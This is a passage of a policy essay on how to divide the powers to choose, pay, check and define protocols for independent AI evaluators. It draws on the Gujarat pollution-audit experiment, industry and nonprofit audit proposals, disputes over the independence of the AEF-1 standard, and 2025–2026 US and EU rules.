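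Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together and had too few plants to test them separately, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The changes also depend on one another. If a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses, the plant can shop for a lenient one. If auditors were assigned at random but paid the old price, they wouldn't have enough money to take the readings. And without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still accept a bribe.

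Two findings hint at the separate effects. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a surprise check of one of their readings there. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time.

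### From factories to AI models

The experiment is strong evidence that the same auditor may report differently depending on who chooses, pays and checks it. Duflo and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to other industries, and AI testing differs from pollution auditing in important ways.

Most importantly, the Gujarat experiment did not test who should write the protocol, because the state's rules already set what to measure and how. Changing who chose the auditor did not fix a flaw in that protocol. Auditors under both sets of rules booked their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution-control equipment just for that day.

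A repeat reading in Gujarat also came close to the true answer. But in an AI test, a second evaluator who uses the same weak harness will get the same misleadingly low score. A useful check would let the second evaluator use a better harness or a larger budget.

Random assignment also needs enough evaluators who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all certified for the same work. The AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the September open letter, has only 12 member organisations, and their skills differ. A specialist in biological risk can't replace a team that tests for deception. Evaluators could be assigned at random within each specialty, but with only two or three to choose from, each would soon be assigned to the same developer again.

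Spot checks also work less well when there are few reports. If each report has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them checked. For an AI evaluator that publishes three reports a year and falsifies them all, the yearly chance is only 49%. Checking half the reports would raise this to 88% and might be affordable for automated cyber tests.

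### What developers know and have to protect

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most powerful models, gives the developers' side in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It says outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it, and that developers bring in assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Under this approach, the developer decides when outsiders come in and how much they see.

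The Forum has several good reasons for this. Internal teams know their systems and how they built them. Repeating a test exactly may require a near-identical version of the model, and it may reveal commercial secrets or depend on computer systems that the company can't share securely. Few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work, and without common technical standards their results are hard to compare.

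A model without safeguards is dangerous if stolen, and every outside team with access gives thieves another way to get it. Developers would be careless to give that access to anyone who asked.

The Forum sees value in outside testing because repeating a developer's tests, it says, often reveals errors in the original work, biased scoring, or results that change with small differences in wording. It also recommends that assessors use their own methods to test models near or above a danger threshold. For models far below the threshold, it says a targeted check of the developer's work may be enough. That is sensible, but the developer's own tests would usually determine whether a model is far below the threshold. If those tests were too weak to detect a dangerous capability, the model would also get the lighter outside check.

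These arguments support some of the four powers much better than others. A developer's knowledge is a good reason to let it comment on the protocol and help with the harness. Its secrets justify secure access and narrow redactions. Neither is a reason to let it choose its own evaluator or block a report. The shortage of evaluators is a stronger reason to let developers choose the evaluator, at least for now, but an independent body could keep a list of teams with adequate skills and security.

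An industry body could keep such a list and collect fees from its members. It would treat rivals more equally than a single developer would. But all its members would benefit from a standard they could easily pass, so the public would need some other protection against a weak protocol.

### Private auditors with graded levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that private auditors, whether companies or nonprofits, get deep and secure access to confidential information so they can check developers' safety claims. They argue that publishing more information isn't enough, because many important details should stay secret and take expertise to interpret. Companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms.

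The four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. As the levels rise, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and move from conclusions mainly about one system to an examination of the whole company. At the highest level, they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

Level 1 is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to soon reach Level 2, where the auditor sees more confidential information and relies less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, so no private audit can currently rule out deception by the company.

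Under the proposal, auditors would define their own measures and criteria, and companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The public might see a redacted report, while the company's board and in some cases regulators would get the full text. An arrangement like this might have avoided some of the dispute over METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic, in which a parliamentary committee asked for a confidential copy.

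The weak points are how auditors are chosen and paid. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for auditors, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and urgently looking for other ways to pay auditors. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002. But those companies still hire and pay their own auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

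Many of the people who favour private auditing would also do the auditing. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research. Avani Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, asked who audits the AI auditors in *Schellman CEO* (2026), an opinion article about a "giant loophole" in the White House accord. This is a reason to let someone else set the rules for auditors, though not to reject these people's arguments, since those who test models know the problems best.

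*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, comes closer to the Gujarat reforms. It proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers would no longer choose their auditors or pay them directly. However, the fee scheme is "opt-in", and a developer that wants a lenient auditor has the most reason to stay out. Congress could deal with this by, for example, making membership a condition of government contracts.

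### Government testers

A government institute doesn't depend on developers for money or future contracts. It may also know things that developers don't. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that outside assessment may be particularly helpful in classified areas, where companies may lack the data or expertise. A law could give an institute a right of access that no company could withdraw. AISI has no such right and has depended on developers' cooperation.

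According to AISI, an international network of government institutes completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026 to support outside evaluators and make their results easier to compare. Guidance like this could provide the common protocol that a pool of evaluators would need.

Governments may lack the staff and speed to do all the testing, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want private auditors. Government testing is also vulnerable to politics. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have limited the independence and expertise of US federal agencies, and that their neutral technical oversight will suffer. A government might also go easy on a company it depends on, or be harsh with one it dislikes. If the same officials choose the evaluator, write the protocol and keep the results secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company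 was favored or punished.

### How independent are the evaluators?

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent AI evaluations. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, founded and chairs the Forum. Under AEF-1, the developer may not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. METR used the checklist in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

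The Forum's open letter of September 2026 went further. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed it, as did several people who work for evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum set out five minimum conditions for embedded evaluators:

- They should be independent of the companies, keep full editorial control, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company should bring in several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree.
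- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak to the company's board without a filter.
- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such findings.
- Evaluators should have the same access as a company's own highly privileged staff.

These conditions would prevent a company from controlling what an evaluator writes. But the letter asks companies to "rely on" independent evaluators and doesn't call for anyone else to choose them. A company could meet all five conditions and still invite only evaluators it expects to be lenient. Inviting several organisations helps somewhat, because the company would have to find several lenient ones.

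Bak-Coleman (2026) argued on 28 November in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's members are too close to the industry to count as independent. Many of their staff have worked for AI companies, and some of their money comes from charities funded by billionaires who also invest in those companies. Bak-Coleman applied a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. People might well distrust an organisation that inspected oil companies if its donors had made their money from oil.

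Bak-Coleman expected defenders to reply that some donors had moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and that former employees had sold theirs or changed their views. He answered that the problem lies in the structure and in how the public sees it, whatever the motives of individuals.

People involved in the project then pointed Bak-Coleman to the AEF-1 standard. He responded on 3 December by criticising the standard itself in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

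AEF-1's checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or its direct competitors. An evaluator who has just left the company, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman found that the checklist for METR's assessment of Anthropic recorded "No" even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. He also points to a METR team member who had recently left OpenAI and contributed to a report that covered OpenAI. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks about interests from the previous 48 months.

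The Anthropic case is less damaging than it sounds, because Bak-Coleman learned about the job talks from METR's own published disclosures. But METR disclosed more than the checklist required, and another evaluator might not. The Forum could easily close this gap by asking about recent jobs, past consulting and current job talks. A ban on recent employees would have greater drawbacks in a field with so few experts, although Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods.

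Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a developer from controlling an evaluator that tests a rival. In November, OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. Nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds. A rival with influence over an evaluator could push its results toward an alarming verdict.

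His criticism about future access is harder to answer, and METR has acknowledged that the prospect of future access creates pressure. A checklist can't remove that pressure while the company decides whom to invite back. Random assignment can reduce it because the company no longer controls the next invitation.

Bak-Coleman's last complaint is that AEF-1 lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Some evaluators disclose more than AEF-1 requires. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. This money was all unrestricted donations, and none of it came from the companies themselves. The policy rules out funding that would give a donor editorial control.

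This openness is good, but it confirms that more than a third of one evaluator's income came from people who work for companies it might test. This financial link may soon grow. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient Giving, which funds Redwood Research and other safety work, could have an extra $40 billion a year to give, depending on two AI companies' stock-market listings. Donors who hold shares would lose money if a damning report lowered the price. They may still want tough scrutiny, and nobody has shown that a donor changed an evaluator's findings.

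Evaluators can't simply refuse industry money, because they have few other sources of funding. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls the current assessment landscape unsustainable. If developers had to pay a fee into a common fund, the money would still come from industry, but no donor or developer could withdraw its share after an unwelcome report.

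### What laws and official frameworks settle

Governments have required more disclosure, and some now want outside audits, but the developer usually still chooses the evaluator.

The European Union has gone furthest toward requiring outside evaluations. Developers can sign its Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Code requires independent outside evaluations in specified situations. A signatory can skip them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The signatory finds and chooses the evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about how qualified and independent these evaluators should be.

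The AI Act also allows the European Commission to demand access to a model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. In such a case, a public authority would choose the evaluator and set the protocol.

American states have mostly required AI developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and reports that describe any third-party evaluations, as Alston & Bird explain. It doesn't require them to commission such evaluations. The Illinois legislature went further in 2026 by passing SB 315. According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, the bill's main difference from the California and New York laws is that it requires independent third-party audits.

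California may also regulate the evaluators. In June 2026, two legislators said they would amend their bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, so that the bills work together and set standards for third-party assessors, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

In the same month, President Trump signed an executive order on the most powerful models. Lawfare reported in October that the order calls for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

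In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. The public therefore can't tell what protocol the government uses or what result would lead it to hold back a model. This secrecy is a clear weakness of government testing, and a rule requiring officials to publish the protocol and the verdict would remove much of it.

The White House accord of 29 September gives companies a larger role. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to set up internal controls, work with an "independent external auditor" that assesses whether the controls work, and create a board committee to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says that turning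 these steps into law over time may make sense. Trump also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. They may therefore choose their auditors before settling the standards those auditors will apply. Each company will hire its own auditor, as companies did in Gujarat before the experiment, except that Gujarat's auditors had to report to a regulator.

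The audits still have some value, because an auditor can find honest mistakes and a board warned in writing will find it harder to claim ignorance. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. A company might use a lenient audit as a defence after an accident.

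Congress could change these terms. According to IAPP, a bipartisan draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would greatly expand the Illinois idea of independent audits for large developers. Federal law might also override state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft Great American AI Act with state rules, identifies this as one of the most contested issues.

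Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

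Both provisions have a reasonable purpose. Licences can protect established auditors from competition, and a court can stop officials from blocking a model for political reasons. But if anyone may act as an evaluator and the developer chooses among them, a lenient evaluator can easily find clients. The government would then need strong evidence of danger to block a model, and some of that evidence might have to come from evaluators the developer chose.

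Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### A workable division of the powers

The evidence favours splitting the four powers between different bodies. A public body, such as a government institute, could set minimum requirements for elicitation, and the evaluator could write the detailed protocol. The developer would comment before the test, and the evaluator would publish those comments with its replies. If the two disagreed and running the test both ways was too expensive, the evaluator would decide.

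An independent body would keep a list of evaluators with adequate skills and security, and pick one at random from the relevant specialty. The developer could object to the choice for a stated reason, such as a tie to a competitor, but could not suggest a replacement. Developers would pay into a common fund, which would pay evaluators a flat fee and cover repeat tests by a second team.

The evaluator would decide what to publish. A developer could ask for redactions to protect security or genuine trade secrets. If the evaluator refused, someone who had read both versions would settle the dispute. As in METR's agreement with Anthropic, evaluators could always publish their verdict and disclose any redactions.

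Nobody has tried this combination for AI, and the Gujarat experiment supports only the parts about choosing, paying and checking. The arrangement would also be slower than a private agreement, which is a serious drawback when a new model appears every few months. The independent body could reduce the delay by assigning evaluators for a year at a time, so that they were ready before each model was. But a year inside one company could also make an evaluator sympathetic to it, so the body should rotate them.

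Some of this could start without a new law. The companies that signed the White House accord could ask an independent body to draw their auditors from a common list, and pay the auditors' fees through that body. A company that disliked an auditor could still leave, as companies could in METR's pilot. Only a law could prevent that, so without one the body should announce every departure.
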